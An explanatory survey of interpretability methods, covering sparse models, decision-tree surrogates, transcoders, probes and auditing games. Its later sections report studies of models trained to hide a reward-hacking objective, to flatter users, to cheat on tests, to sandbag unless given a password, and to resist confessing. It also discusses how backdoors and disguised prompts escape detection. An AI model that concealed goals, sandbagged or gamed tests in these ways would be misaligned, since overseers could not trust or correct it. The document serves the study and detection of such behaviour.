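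Even this overstates how well the model is understood. The descriptions cover when a weight matters but not what it does, and the study sampled only the blocks of ordinary neurons, not attention. The tests also used ordinary text. A weight that matters only when a rare trigger appears would have almost no measurable effect on such text, so the method would have nothing to describe.

However, the method may miss weights that people could understand, because its functions look at a few neighbouring tokens and can't easily express conditions such as "inside an open string" or "refers to a person". It does better on weights with large effects, robustly describing roughly a quarter of them in the sparse models.

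### The cost of sparsity, and bridges to dense models

Sparse models take 100 to 1,000 times as much computation to train and run as dense models of similar ability. Gao and colleagues think better methods could reduce this, partly because many neurons in their models currently never fire. But they don't expect sparse models to ever match the capabilities of the best dense ones. In *The difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity*, Gao writes that having to train new models is a downside, which the team accepts because the resulting circuits are so clean.

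Gao and colleagues also struggled to keep models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights, although making a model wider with the same number of nonzero weights improved both its ability and its circuits. Commenting on Gao's forum announcement (2025), the AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo asked how the method could scale to the circuits behind a model's high-level goals, which presumably involve far more than two neurons and two attention channels. Gao and colleagues expect circuits for complex behaviour to be extremely large, and people may need automated help to read them. They also accept that capable models may do some things in ways that have no simple description, as Lillicrap and Kording suspected.

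Researchers can still use sparse models by connecting them to dense ones. Gao and colleagues trained a sparse model alongside a dense model with the same number of layers, and added "bridges" that translate each model's activations into the other's. They also ran mixtures of the two models, taking some layers from each, and trained the sparse model to make the mixtures' predictions match the dense model's.

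This lets researchers find an interpretable node in the sparse model, change it, and translate the change to the dense model. In a test with a double-quoted string, they changed the sparse model's quote type channel to match what it would be for a single-quoted string. Translated to the dense model, this change sharply raised the probability that the model would close the string with a single quote. A similar attempt to make the dense model treat a line beginning with "return" as if it began with "while" had a weaker effect.

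Gao and colleagues call these results preliminary. The results show that a node in the sparse model can control something in the dense model, but not that the two models work the same way throughout. They suggest training a bridged model only on important behaviour, such as deception or refusal. This would take fewer resources than explaining all of the dense model's behaviour and might contribute to a safety case.

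Other researchers are trying to avoid sparse training. Yan, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction*, approximate a weight matrix in a finished model as the product of two sparse ones:

W ≈ A × B

Each unit between A and B has only a few connections on each side, and researchers can ablate it separately. Yan and colleagues applied this method to single matrices in models with up to 27 billion parameters, and to all the attention and neuron matrices of the much smaller GPT-2 Small. Their circuits needed fewer connections than circuits from competing methods that imitated the model equally well. The result still only approximates the original model, so an explanation of it may miss some of what the original does.

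Ordinary models may also be less tangled than researchers have assumed. Arora, Wu and colleagues report in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that a standard language model's computation can be described as sparsely with its neurons as with features from sparse autoencoders. If so, ordinary training may provide some of the benefits of sparse training without the drawbacks, though a sparse description isn't necessarily readable.

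### Unreadable information at low magnitude

Anthropic had already tried a cheaper change to the design of language models, and found that it moved some of the unreadable information out of sight. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Softmax Linear Units*, replaced the function that turns a neuron's total into its activation with one called SoLU:

SoLU(x) = x × softmax(x)

Softmax turns a list of numbers into positive shares that add up to 1, with much larger shares for larger numbers. Multiplying each neuron's value by its share leaves four neurons at (4, 0, 0, 0) almost unchanged but shrinks (1, 1, 1, 1) to a quarter of its size. A feature therefore loses most of its strength if it is spread over several neurons instead of having one to itself.

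On its own, this made the models perform like ordinary ones 30–50% smaller. Elhage and colleagues recovered the lost performance by adding a LayerNorm, a standard operation that rescales a layer's activations to a fixed spread. In models with up to 40 layers, people found a plausible meaning for about 60% of neurons, compared with 35% in ordinary models. They had one or two minutes per neuron and didn't know which kind of model it came from. With 64 layers, the gap was smaller, at 42% compared with 33%.

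The LayerNorm can also undo the suppression. If a spread-out feature shrinks to a quarter of its size and nothing stronger is present, the LayerNorm scales it up again for the next layer. People inspecting the neurons before the LayerNorm would see only faint activations and could easily ignore them.

Elhage and colleagues checked a neuron that seemed to respond to the words "left" and "right". Its weak activations were far more likely to be unrelated to those words after the LayerNorm than before it. This was an informal check of one neuron, by a researcher who knew which examples were which. But it fits the team's suspicion that some features had become harder to study, and that anyone looking only at the SoLU activations could wrongly believe they understood all the features. The team also later lost confidence in the 60% figure, because the readers had seen only the text that activated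 each neuron most strongly.

Weight-sparse models can store information in the size of an activation, which resembles leakage in concept bottleneck models. The bracket counter does this, and Gao and colleagues could predict its failures only because they had worked out what the size represented.

### A large model built around concepts

Most language models designed to be interpretable are small research models. *Graphical Design of Interpretable Architectures* (2026) describes Steerling-8B, which has about 8 billion parameters, as the largest publicly available one. The company Guide Labs released it in February 2026. In *Steerling-8B* (2026), the company claimed it was the first interpretable model that could trace any token it generates to the prompt, to concepts people understand and to its training data.

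Guide Labs' *Scaling Interpretable Language Models to 8 Billion Parameters* describes a bottleneck that "forces every prediction through human-interpretable concepts". The company's later account, *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026), is more modest. Just before predicting a token, the model rebuilds its internal state as a sum:

state = named concepts + concepts the model found itself + residual

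The final prediction is a linear function of this sum, so anyone can calculate exactly how much each part contributed. If a token scores 5 points, for instance, 2 might come from named concepts, 2 from discovered ones and 1 from the residual. But the calculation doesn't show how the transformer arrived at the concepts, a limitation the bird classifiers share. Guide Labs itself calls the model "not a fully transparent model".

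Guide Labs reports that using concepts lowers performance by a small amount that doesn't change with scale. On seven benchmarks, its Steerling-8B averaged 51.6%, while six open models of similar size, trained with 2 to 16 times as much computation, averaged 58%. The company also says its model beats those trained with comparable amounts of computation. It did beat two of the three that used about twice as much, but the third scored 61.8%.

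Independent tests of whether people can control the model through its concepts have had mixed results. Barbiero and colleagues found that suppressing a group of related concepts reduced the probability of the associated words almost to zero, and that injecting the group raised it. The concepts therefore affect which words the model uses, but changing word use is easier than correcting a judgement.

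Basu, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability without actionability*, tried to correct Steerling-8B's medical judgements by adjusting its concepts. They gave the model 400 cases, 144 of them dangerous, and it recognised the danger in 51. They then adjusted the 20 concepts most associated with each type of danger, using a set of cases in which the model had missed 85 dangers and caught 47. The best of the five settings they tried corrected 17 of the misses but made 25 of the correct answers wrong. Suppressing randomly chosen concepts corrected 26 misses and made 29 correct answers wrong, and the difference wasn't statistically significant. The best setting switched the danger concepts off, which should have made the model miss more dangers if the concepts had worked as their names suggest.

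The study may slightly underrate the model. Basu and colleagues describe its concepts as medical, but Guide Labs drew them from web text, scientific writing and code, so few may have suited the task. They also judged the answers by searching for keywords. In the same study, pushing the activations of an ordinary model, Qwen 2.5 7B, in a single direction fixed 19 of 79 misses and broke only 4 of 65 correct answers, though the researchers had derived that direction from the same cases.

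## Readable stand-ins for ordinary networks

Most organisations use networks that weren't designed to be readable, and retraining them under the constraints described so far would be expensive. To understand such a network, people can instead build a readable stand-in. This can be a surrogate model, which copies only the network's outputs, or a replacement model, which also imitates some of the network's internal steps.

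### Copying a classifier into a decision tree

Jacobs, Beltiukov and colleagues (2022), in *AI/ML for Network Security*, presented a program called Trustee that extracts a decision tree from any classifier. It needs only the classifier's answers and a set of inputs, usually the training data. It works in four steps:

1. It labels the data with the classifier's answers, draws a random sample (30% is the suggested starting point) and trains a tree on part of it.
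2. It tests the tree on the rest of the sample, adds the cases where the tree and the classifier disagree to the data, and starts again with a new sample, about 50 times.
3. It keeps the tree with the highest fidelity, meaning the one that best reproduces the classifier's answers, and cuts it down to the few branches that handle the most inputs.
4. It repeats all of this about ten times and outputs the tree that agrees most often with the others.

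The last step guards against chance variation in sampling. When Jacobs and colleagues left it out and extracted 50 trees from one classifier, most of the trees agreed closely, but a few agreed with the rest only about 80% of the time.

Jacobs and colleagues applied Trustee to seven published models that handle network traffic. Not all of these detect attacks, and at least one is a random forest (a large collection of decision trees), not a neural network. The trees Trustee produced had fidelity scores of 0.99 or 1, where 1 is a perfect match. Jacobs and colleagues describe four of the models in detail, and in each case the tree led them to a serious fault.

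### A detector that had learned the file format

One of the four was a neural network that detects whether encrypted traffic comes from a VPN, a service that routes a user's traffic through another server. Its input is the first 784 bytes of each recorded session, and its developers had reported precision and recall of at least 99.9%. The tree that Trustee extracted used only three of those bytes, numbers 43, 47 and 49, and matched the network's output on every test case.

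Jacobs and colleagues then looked up what the bytes meant. In this data set, all the ordinary recordings include an Ethernet header, which holds the machines' hardware addresses, but about 90% of the VPN recordings don't. As a result, byte 49 in most VPN recordings is a protocol number, either 6 or 17, while in ordinary recordings it is part of the sending machine's hardware address and is usually larger. The tree first tests whether byte 49 is 17 or less, and the result depends on how somebody saved the recordings, not on VPNs.

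The researchers tested this explanation on the network. They altered the three bytes in the VPN recordings to look like those in ordinary ones, which would make the tree misclassify every VPN recording. Then they altered longer stretches of bytes. The F1 score combines precision and recall, and a perfect score is 1.

| Bytes altered | Network's average F1 score |
|---|---|
| None | 0.955 |
| 43, 47 and 49 | 0.955 |
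| 32 to 63 | 0.856 |
| 0 to 63 | 0.734 |
| 0 to 127 | 0.398 |

Altering the three bytes made no difference to the network, so it did not depend on them, even though a tree that used only those bytes had matched it perfectly. The network had other shortcuts in the same headers. Its performance fell to little better than a coin toss only after the researchers scrambled the first 128 bytes, about a sixth of the input.

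The tree indicated the right kind of fault but the wrong details, so an engineer who relied on it and deleted the three bytes would not have fixed anything. Changing the network's inputs and running it again confirmed the fault, and the tree was useful for choosing which inputs to change.

### Attacks that differed slightly from the training data

The other three models do detect attacks. The random forest was trained on CIC-IDS-2017, a popular artificial data set with 13 kinds of attack. In one of these, Heartbleed, an attacker sends a server a message with an overstated length, and the server fills out its reply with private data from its memory. The tree separated every Heartbleed attack from everything else by the size of the largest packet the server sent back. When Jacobs and colleagues removed that feature, the total time between the server's packets worked almost as well.

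Both features were high because the people who made the data set had never closed the connection between messages. Jacobs and colleagues generated 1,000 new Heartbleed attacks that closed the connection once the server had leaked its data. The classifier, which had caught every Heartbleed attack in the original test data, caught none of the new ones.

A second system, nPrintML, reads 4,480 bits from the headers of a session's first packets. The tree showed that nPrintML relied on a counter that limits how far a packet can travel. The counter distinguished the two groups because the data set's attackers were outside the network and its ordinary users were inside. The researchers deleted this counter and retrained the system, then did the same with other prominent fields until only the optional fields of one header were left. The system still scored 0.990. However, it detected none of 1,344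 denial-of-service flows in real traffic from a university campus. The third system, Kitsune, looks for anomalies, and its tree depended mainly on the number of packets per second. When Jacobs and colleagues spread an attack's packets out over time, the anomaly scores fell into the range for harmless traffic.

The code and data for these models were public, and Jacobs and colleagues say that the models don't represent the field. Finding the faults also takes somebody who knows network protocols, who has to look at Trustee's tree and realise that byte 49 shouldn't matter.

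The VPN case complicates Rudin's advice to use readable models from the start. A decision tree with three questions was as accurate as the neural network on the test data and just as useless outside it. But anyone who had started with the tree would probably have noticed the problem much sooner, which supports her view that readable models help people find errors in their data.

### Why a matching tree can't certify a network

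Jacobs and colleagues warn that finding no shortcut doesn't show that a model can be trusted. There are three reasons for this.

The first is that Trustee runs the classifier only on traffic already in the data. Suppose somebody has altered the VPN network so that it outputs "not a VPN" whenever eight particular bytes match a secret code. Eight bytes have 2⁶⁴ possible values, or about 18 billion billion, and the data almost certainly doesn't contain the right one. The altered network and the original would then give identical outputs on every recording, so no method that only compares outputs on those recordings could tell them apart.

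A perfect score on a sample also doesn't rule out disagreement on other ordinary inputs. If a tree and a network agree on 10,000 randomly chosen cases, we can be 95% confident that they disagree on no more than about 300 in a million similar cases. This limit doesn't apply to an attacker's inputs, which can differ from the sampled cases.

The third reason is pruning. The unpruned tree for the random forest had 899 nodes, too many for anyone to understand, so Jacobs and colleagues kept only the three branches that handled the most traffic. They argue that rare branches often reflect quirks of the training data, so people can ignore them when explaining a model's most important decisions. This is sensible for finding common shortcuts, but if a backdoor appeared in the tree, it would be in one of the rare branches that pruning removes.

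### Splitting activations into features

No small tree could imitate a language model, so researchers build stand-ins for parts of its insides. Many of them start with a sparse autoencoder, a small network that rewrites a layer's activations as a mixture of a few features chosen from a very long list. If x is the list of activations, the autoencoder computes

f = ReLU(Wx + b)
x̂ = Df + c

Here f contains the strength of each feature, most of which should be zero. Each column of D is one feature's direction, x̂ is the reconstruction of x, and b and c are constants. Training adjusts W, D, b and c to minimise

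‖x − x̂‖² + λ × (sum of the feature strengths)

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is a penalty that favours using few features, and λ sets how much it counts. The directions in D have a fixed length because training could otherwise avoid the penalty by making the strengths tiny and the directions long.

An autoencoder can undo the superposition in the earlier example, where one number, x, stores "car" minus "dog". It can represent x with two features, ReLU(x) for the car and ReLU(−x) for the dog, and reconstruct x as the first minus the second. If x is 4, a car feature of 4 would reconstruct it exactly. But with λ at 1, a car feature of 3.5 gives a lower total of squared error and penalty (0.25 + 3.5 = 3.75, compared with 0 + 4 = 4). So the penalty that makes the features readable also makes the reconstruction slightly wrong. The autoencoder also can't recover a car and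 a dog that have cancelled out.

A sparse autoencoder describes only the activations at one point in the network, while a transcoder also describes how the network computes the next ones. The transcoder takes the input of a block of neurons and predicts the block's output, again through a few active features, so researchers can put it in the block's place.

Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, used a version called a cross-layer transcoder. Each feature reads from one layer and can write to that layer and all later ones:

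features at layer k = JumpReLU(Wₖ × input at layer k)
output at layer n = sum of (Dₖₙ × features at layer k) for every k up to n

JumpReLU outputs zero until its input passes a threshold, and then outputs the whole input. The matrix Dₖₙ contains what the features at layer k write to layer n. Training minimises the error summed over all layers plus a sparsity penalty. The penalty levels off for strong features, so it acts more like a count of active features.

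The Anthropic team built these transcoders for an 18-layer research model and Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model released in October 2024.

| | 18-layer model | Claude 3.5 Haiku |
|---|---|---|
| Features in the largest transcoder | 10 million | 30 million |
| Features active per token, on average | 88 | 235 |
| Reconstruction error | 11.5% | 21.7% |

When the transcoder replaced every block of neurons in the 18-layer model, the resulting replacement model's most likely next token matched the original's for 50% of prompts. The test used only prompts that the original completed correctly with less than 80% confidence, so the match would probably be better on easier text. But errors in early layers feed into later ones and grow.

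To study a particular prompt, Ameisen and colleagues therefore correct the replacement model. They run the original model, record the transcoder's error at each point, and add it back. They also copy the original's attention patterns, which determine how much each token draws on the others. The corrected model matches the original's output perfectly on that prompt, but this is no evidence that the features are the right ones, because the corrections would make up the difference however bad the transcoder was.

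### An acronym, from prompt to graph

Ameisen and colleagues gave the 18-layer model the text "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", and it completed the made-up acronym with "DAG". They then drew an attribution graph, a diagram of what influenced what in the corrected replacement model. Its nodes are the tokens of the prompt, the active features, the corrections (called error nodes) and the possible outputs. An arrow's strength is the activation of the node it starts from, multiplied by the weight between the two nodes. If a "Digital" feature has an activation of 2 and a weight of 1.5 to a feature that promotes the letter D, it contributes 3 to that feature. The strengths of all the arrows into a feature add up to its total before the threshold.

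Even a short prompt can produce millions of arrows, so a program removes the nodes and arrows with little influence on the output. This typically removes nine out of ten nodes and reduces the explained behaviour by about 20%. The researchers then label the remaining features by looking at text that activates them, and group those that do the same job. For example, they grouped three features that responded to the word "digital" in different contexts or with different capitalisation, because all that mattered here was that the word begins with D.

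The simplified graph has three main paths. "Digital" activates features that promote D as the first of the missing letters, "Analytics" does the same for A in second place and "Group" for G in third. All three paths lead to a set of features that promote "DAG". Other features indicate that the text is in an acronym and that the acronym already has an N. The word "National" has hardly any influence in the graph. The researchers suspect that this word works mainly by changing the attention patterns, which are fixed in the graph.

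These findings describe the stand-in, so the team tested them on the original model by reversing the activation of each group of features and seeing what changed. Suppressing a word's features weakened the features for its initial. Suppressing the features for either "Digital" or "Analytics" weakened those that promoted the pair "DA", as expected from the graph.

The companion paper, *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025), reports a more demanding test. The researchers asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for the capital of the state containing Dallas. The graph had a path from "Dallas" to "Texas" to "Austin", and also a more direct one. The researchers then suppressed the Texas features in the original model and switched on California features found with a similar prompt about Oakland. The model answered "Sacramento". If it had only memorised an association between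 Dallas and Austin, this change would not have produced the capital of California.

Some of these tests are less informative because the method holds activations fixed up to a chosen layer, so effects on features before that layer automatically agree with the graph's direct arrows. Ameisen and colleagues also tried several layers and usually reported the one with the largest effect. Lindsey and colleagues consider the effect on the model's actual output the most important evidence. They finalized their labels and groups before running the tests, which makes it harder to adjust the explanation to fit the results.

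### How much the graphs explain

Lindsey and colleagues say the graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Their published examples come from that quarter, and even those capture only a small part of what the model does. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), a summary of the two papers, adds that it takes a person a few hours to understand a graph, even for a prompt of tens of words. If "a few" means three and the failures take as long as the successes, each insight takes about twelve hours.

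Reading one of the circuits in OpenAI's weight-sparse models took a similar time, about a day, but those circuits describe how a model does a whole task, while an attribution graph covers one token of one answer. Anthropic notes that modern models produce chains of reasoning thousands of words long. The figures are from March 2025, and AI systems may have taken over some of the reading since then, but someone would still have to check their reports.

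The method fails on some prompts, and spending more hours on them wouldn't help. When asked which year the Second World War ended, with 1945 as option B, Claude 3.5 Haiku answers "B". The graph attributes this to a feature that marks the correct option, but it doesn't show how the model identified 1945 as correct, because that step happens in the attention patterns. Graphs also leave out inactive features, which are sometimes the most important ones. Claude 3.5 Haiku has features for declining to answer that are active by default, and recognising a famous name suppresses them. To explain why the model invented a fact, researchers need to know why those features were off, but the graph doesn't show them by default.

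The failure that matters most for security came when Ameisen and colleagues tried to trace the model's refusal of a malware request disguised with scrambled spelling and capitals. Almost all the nodes on the disguised words were error nodes, which have no incoming arrows and no readable meaning. They think this happened because the prompt was so unlike the transcoder's training text. Attackers write unusual prompts deliberately, so the explanations may be worst for the inputs a security team most wants to explain.

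### Unstable, split and irrelevant features

A feature helps explain a network only if it reflects the network itself rather than the method used to find it. Barez and colleagues list "dead" features, duplicates, and features that change with the random seed used in training among the known failures of sparse autoencoders. If two equally good autoencoders divide the same activations into different features, there is no basis for treating either set as the network's own.

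Features can also be too specific. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with the word "during", and found no feature promoting this word that was active for all twelve. A related problem is absorption, in which a general feature fails to activate in some cases it should cover because a more specific feature activates instead. For example, a feature for American cities may not respond to New York and Los Angeles because they have features of their own, so someone using it to detect American cities would miss those two.

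Labels are a further source of error, as Wentworth would have predicted. In arithmetic, researchers can check a feature's label against every possible sum, and when Ameisen and colleagues did this, they found many mistakes in their own labels. Working only from text examples, they had labeled one feature as detecting sums ending in 5, when it was actually for adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9. They point out that the problem must be much worse for features that can't be checked this way, such as those for the many subtly different kinds of refusal.

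Other features and connections play little or no part in the behaviour being explained. Two features can have a strong weight between them but never be active on the same text, so the weight has no effect. High activation isn't a reliable sign of importance either. A feature's total influence in the graph predicted the effect of ablating it much better than its activation did. For pairs of features, the correlation between predicted influence and measured effect was 0.72, where 1 would mean that the graph ranked every effect correctly. That is far better than guessing, but many individual arrows may still be wrong.

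Larger transcoders can be better at copying a network's activations but worse at predicting the effects of changing them. Ameisen and colleagues found that reconstruction and interpretability both improved with size, though with diminishing returns, and that features became more specific. They also changed activations in the corrected stand-in and in the original network to compare the effects. The effects were reasonably similar one layer later, but the differences grew with every further layer, and the sizes of the effects diverged more for larger transcoders.

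Cross-layer transcoders are also large. In the 18-layer model, which has 17 blocks of neurons to replace, a cross-layer feature writes to nine layers on average, so the transcoder needs nine times as many output weights as one whose features each write to a single layer. Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge that a transcoder takes a lot of resources to build, but argue that it is worthwhile because researchers can use the same one for any number of prompts. Anthropic has released tools for drawing attribution graphs, so outside researchers can look for circuits themselves, but they need a model whose weights are public. Orgad and colleagues observe that most interpretability methods need direct access to a model's weights and activations, which the companies with the most powerful models often don't share. Trustee can work on a model without that access because it needs only the model's answers.

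### Probes for known concepts

People who already know what they are looking for have a much cheaper option. A probe is a simple classifier that reads a network's activations. To detect requests for malware, for example, somebody collects prompts that do and don't ask for it, records the activations x for each, and fits

score = w · x + b

so that the score is positive for the malware requests and negative for the rest. This is the file score again, with activations as its inputs. It takes one direction, w, instead of millions, and training chooses that direction for this concept. A sparse autoencoder does well at the same job only if one of its features, or a small group of them, happens to match.

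The disappointing results that Nanda and colleagues had with autoencoder features, described earlier, are further evidence for using simpler tools. There is therefore little reason to start with an autoencoder when monitoring for a known danger.

A probe shows that information is present in a network's activations, but not that the network uses it. Barez and colleagues say that researchers used probes between 2016 and 2019 to compile a rich catalogue of what activations contain, but caution that deciding what such findings prove still takes care. A probe for malware requests, for example, might also have learned to recognise the style of its training prompts. Probes also can't find concepts that nobody thought to look for.

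The main reply from defenders of autoencoders and transcoders concerns this last weakness. Anthropic gives an example from its study of rhyming poems, in which the researchers expected to show that Claude 3.5 Haiku chooses its rhymes only when it gets to the end of a line. Instead, after a line ending in "grab it", they found features for "rabbit" and "habit" active before the model began the next line. When they suppressed the "rabbit" features, the model wrote a line ending in "habit". They might never have built a probe for planned rhymes, because they didn't expect any. However, they found such features in only about half of the poems they examined, and they can't tell whether the model plans only some of the time or the transcoder misses some of the plans.

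Lindsey and colleagues compare their method to a microscope, which people judge by the discoveries it makes possible. This is a fair standard for science, and the findings about poems meet it. It is less reassuring for security, where people need to know what the method misses.

More recent work tries to avoid long lists of features. A 2026 survey by Barez and colleagues covers methods that explain activations in natural language, including one that fine-tunes a language model to write the explanations. A sentence is easier to read than a graph with hundreds of nodes. But it comes from another model, and a fluent description can be wrong, so it needs the same tests on the original network.

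### Reading the stand-in and understanding the original

A stand-in may even be readable because it differs from the original. Ameisen and colleagues compared two replacement models on the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", which asks for Denmark. In the model whose features each write to a single layer, the graph contained a chain of seven "Copenhagen" features, each activating the next. The cross-layer version reduced the chain to features in the first layer, which made the graph much easier to follow. But the longer graph also showed "Copenhagen" and "Denmark" features reinforcing each other, which the shorter one did not. Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge that if the original model works that way, the shorter graph misrepresents it. They add that even a transcoder with no error on its training data might compute something different on other inputs.

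This is Rudin's objection to explaining black boxes, and replacement models only partly overcome it. Unlike a surrogate tree, a replacement model has to match the original at every layer, which rules out many wrong explanations. Researchers can also check its predictions about the original's internals one at a time, as they did with Texas and California. Only the arrows that pass such a check are known to describe the original as well as the replacement.

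Using the stand-in to make the decisions would remove this problem. This isn't yet practical for language models, because the replacement picks a different token from the original on half of the harder prompts. For the VPN detector, a company could easily run the three-question tree in place of the network. Its staff would understand every decision, but the tree would still classify recordings by their file format.

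## Audits of models with hidden behaviour

Researchers who explain a network seldom have a known answer to check their explanations against. An auditing game provides one. One group plants a behaviour in a model, and another group, which doesn't know what the behaviour is, tries to find it using the tools the rules allow. If investigators who can see inside the model succeed more often than those who can't, seeing inside has helped them understand something about it.

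### A planted objective

Marks and colleagues ran a game of this kind in 2025, the experiment that Amodei cited as early evidence for a "brain scan". They gave a language model an objective, a form of reward hacking (earning high scores by exploiting flaws in the scoring), and trained it to conceal the objective. Four teams of people searched for it. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of them found it.

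That score doesn't show how much interpretability contributed, because investigators can also learn about an objective by talking to the model or by searching its training data. The same investigators can't repeat the audit with fewer tools to measure that contribution, because they already know the objective.

AI agents can repeat this auditing game as often as researchers like. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, published in July 2025, describes an agent that played it. The agent could chat with the model, search the training data by meaning and use interpretability tools. In one run, the output of an interpretability tool suggested that the model recommended bottled water too often, and the agent confirmed this by testing the model.

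The agent solved the game in 13% of runs, often failing because it stuck to an early hypothesis. When Anthropic ran many agents in parallel and had another program combine their findings, the success rate rose to 42%. Just four independent runs would do about as well if somebody could recognise the right answer among them, since at least one would succeed 43% of the time (1 − 0.87⁴). Perhaps the agents tended to make the same mistakes, or the program that combined their findings missed some correct answers.

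Anthropic found that both the interpretability tools and the search of the training data were key to winning. A company auditing its own model usually has that data, but an outside auditor often doesn't. Newer tools may reduce the need for it. On an automated benchmark with a model that was made misaligned on purpose, agents that could read plain-English descriptions of the model's activations did better than baselines and could succeed without the training data.

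Anthropic developed and tested its agent on the same game, so the success rates may not carry over to other models. They also come from a single planted objective.

### Inside tools against outside testing

Sheshadri and colleagues built a much larger test, with 56 models and 14 hidden behaviours. The behaviours include flattering every user, inventing citations about AI safety, and slightly favouring Russia's interests when discussing policy. The researchers planted each behaviour in some models with example conversations in which the model shows it, and in others with 40,000 invented documents describing tests in which the model had shown it. They then trained each model not to confess, using either a milder or a stricter method, which made four models per behaviour.

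The investigator was an agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small language model. It could always chat with the target model, and the researchers gave it one extra tool at a time. It submitted ten guesses after each investigation, which counted as a success if any guess described the planted behaviour. It investigated every model 16 times with each tool.

| Extra tool | Successful runs |
|---|---|
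| None (chat only) | 35.5% |
| Target continues raw text, from many varied openings | 58.0% |
| Target writes the user's next message, in many varied settings | 53.2% |
| Target has to begin its answer with given words, in many variations | 51.6% |
| Summaries of conversations from an automated testing program | 30.9% |
| Activations pushed towards honesty | 22.3% |

The three best tools all work without access to the target model's internals. In each, a second language model writes a varied set of prompts, runs them on the target and returns the results. When the auditing agent had to think of its own prompts, the same three techniques did no better than ordinary chat. The tools still require more access than a customer's chat window gives, because the auditor must be allowed to send the model raw text or choose the first words of its answer.

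Five tools used the target model's internals, and how much they helped depended on how the researchers had trained the target. On models that had learned their behaviour from documents and had the milder secrecy training, these tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%, while having the model continue raw text gave 86.6%. On models that had learned from example conversations and had the same secrecy training, these tools made almost no difference. On models with the stricter secrecy training, they lowered the success rate by 3 to 4 percentage points. No tool of any kind helped much on the hardest models, which combined example conversations with the stricter secrecy training, and where the average success rate was 22.2%.

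The success of raw text may partly be an artefact of how the models were trained. A model that learned its behaviour from thousands of documents describing it will readily write another, but there may be no documents describing a tendency that arose in ordinary training.

Inside tools did help with some behaviours. One model criticised laws regulating AI, and an agent that could only chat with it succeeded in 1 of 16 runs. With features from a sparse autoencoder, the agent noticed activity related to regulation, asked about it and succeeded in 8. With activation oracles, which are language models trained to answer questions about another model's activations, it succeeded in 14. But with each of two outside tools, it succeeded in 15. Another model gave only positive feedback to people from Anthropic and treated everyone else normally. None of the inside tools helped the agent find this behaviour.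 When the model had to write the user's next message, it wrote as users who claimed to work at Anthropic, and the agent found the behaviour in 14 or 15 of 16 runs.

The agent often failed even when it had the right evidence. One planted behaviour was to cheat on impossible programming problems by writing code that only passes the given tests. The autoencoder showed features for the input and output formats of competitive programming, but the agent responded by asking generic questions about puzzles and never found the cheating. Steering towards honesty made some models admit to faults they didn't have, so the agent followed false leads. Sheshadri and colleagues think more capable agents may use such evidence better, so the benchmark measures only how much these tools help one rather weak agent.

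*Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) studied planted misalignment and found that methods that read activations scored well above methods that question the model from outside. The best method on average compared activations from before and after the fine-tuning (the extra training that planted the behaviour). That comparison requires the original model, which an auditor may not have, and it shows only what the last stage of training changed.

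### Models that pretend to be weaker

In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), unlike in the earlier games, the investigators could not assume that there was something to find. Sandbagging means hiding an ability during a test, for instance to appear too weak to be dangerous. A red team prepared five models, two of which performed badly on some tests unless the prompt contained a password. The other three did not sandbag, but the red team gave them odd habits, such as overusing double negatives, to make them look suspicious.

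A blue team of three or four people had 160 person-hours to find the two sandbaggers among five models. They read transcripts, tried different prompts and used probes on the models' activations. They classified only one model correctly, missing one sandbagger and labelling all three honest models as sandbaggers. Calling every model honest would have been right for three of the five.

Reading transcripts failed because the red team had trained the sandbaggers to imitate the answers of a real, weaker model, so their mistakes looked like real limits in ability. The probes did better and correctly indicated deception in one sandbagger on many of the tests. But they also raised false alarms about honest models that behaved oddly, and the blue team found it hard to know when to trust the probes.

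Sheshadri and colleagues cite earlier work, from 2024, in which probes detected when "sleeper agents", models with a backdoor, switched to their hidden behaviour. But in the sandbagging game, probes faced opponents who were trying to defeat the investigators, and double negatives caused false alarms even though they have nothing to do with deception.

In a second phase, the blue team got 80 more person-hours and permission to train the models. Training on a single correct demonstration of a test question restored the full performance of every sandbagger. Some honest models also improved, so the team still classified only two of the five correctly. Training was better at removing sandbagging than at detecting it. Taylor and colleagues recommend that developers use it to remove possible sandbagging for now, which means fixing a fault without understanding the model or knowing whether the fault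 exists.

This remedy may remove sandbagging that depends on a password more easily than sandbagging that a model works out for itself. It also requires demonstrations of correct answers, which may not exist for the most dangerous tasks. The detection results come from only one blue team and ten models, including five from a practice round. Sparse autoencoders and other kinds of probe looked promising after the game, but by then the investigators knew which models were sandbagging.

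### Behaviour that nobody planted

Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, tested inside tools on oddities that ordinary models had picked up by themselves. In one example, a program contained this function:

randomNum(max, min) = floor(random × max) + min

The function call randomNum(10, 2) adds 2 to a random whole number from 0 to 9, so the result is between 2 and 11. Google's model Gemma 3 27B gave the range as 2 to 9. To test whether the names "max" and "min" had caused the mistake, an AI agent renamed them "a" and "b" and ran the prompt again. The mistake dropped from 26 of 30 answers to 1 of 30.

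Thousands of such experiments gave the researchers a set of edits with known effects. They then asked a second agent to predict whether an edit would greatly change the behaviour. The agent always saw the conversation, and in some conditions it could also use one of three tools for inspecting the model's internals. The activation oracle answered the agent's questions, the sparse autoencoder listed active features, and the natural-language autoencoder described individual activations in English.

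The table shows how well three language models did as the predicting agent on 1,294 claims about Gemma. The score is the chance that the agent gives a true claim a higher probability than a false one, so guessing would score 0.5.

| Predicting agent | Conversation only | With activation oracle | With natural-language autoencoder | With sparse autoencoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 0.819 | 0.810 | 0.812 | 0.809 |
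| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.793 | 0.784 | 0.654 | 0.746 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.814 | 0.810 | 0.808 | 0.812 |

None of the tools helped any of the agents, and two of the tools made Gemini worse. The result was the same for a second target model and when Opus could make more calls to the tools. The researchers also ran another AI system overnight to improve the instructions for each tool, but this did not help.

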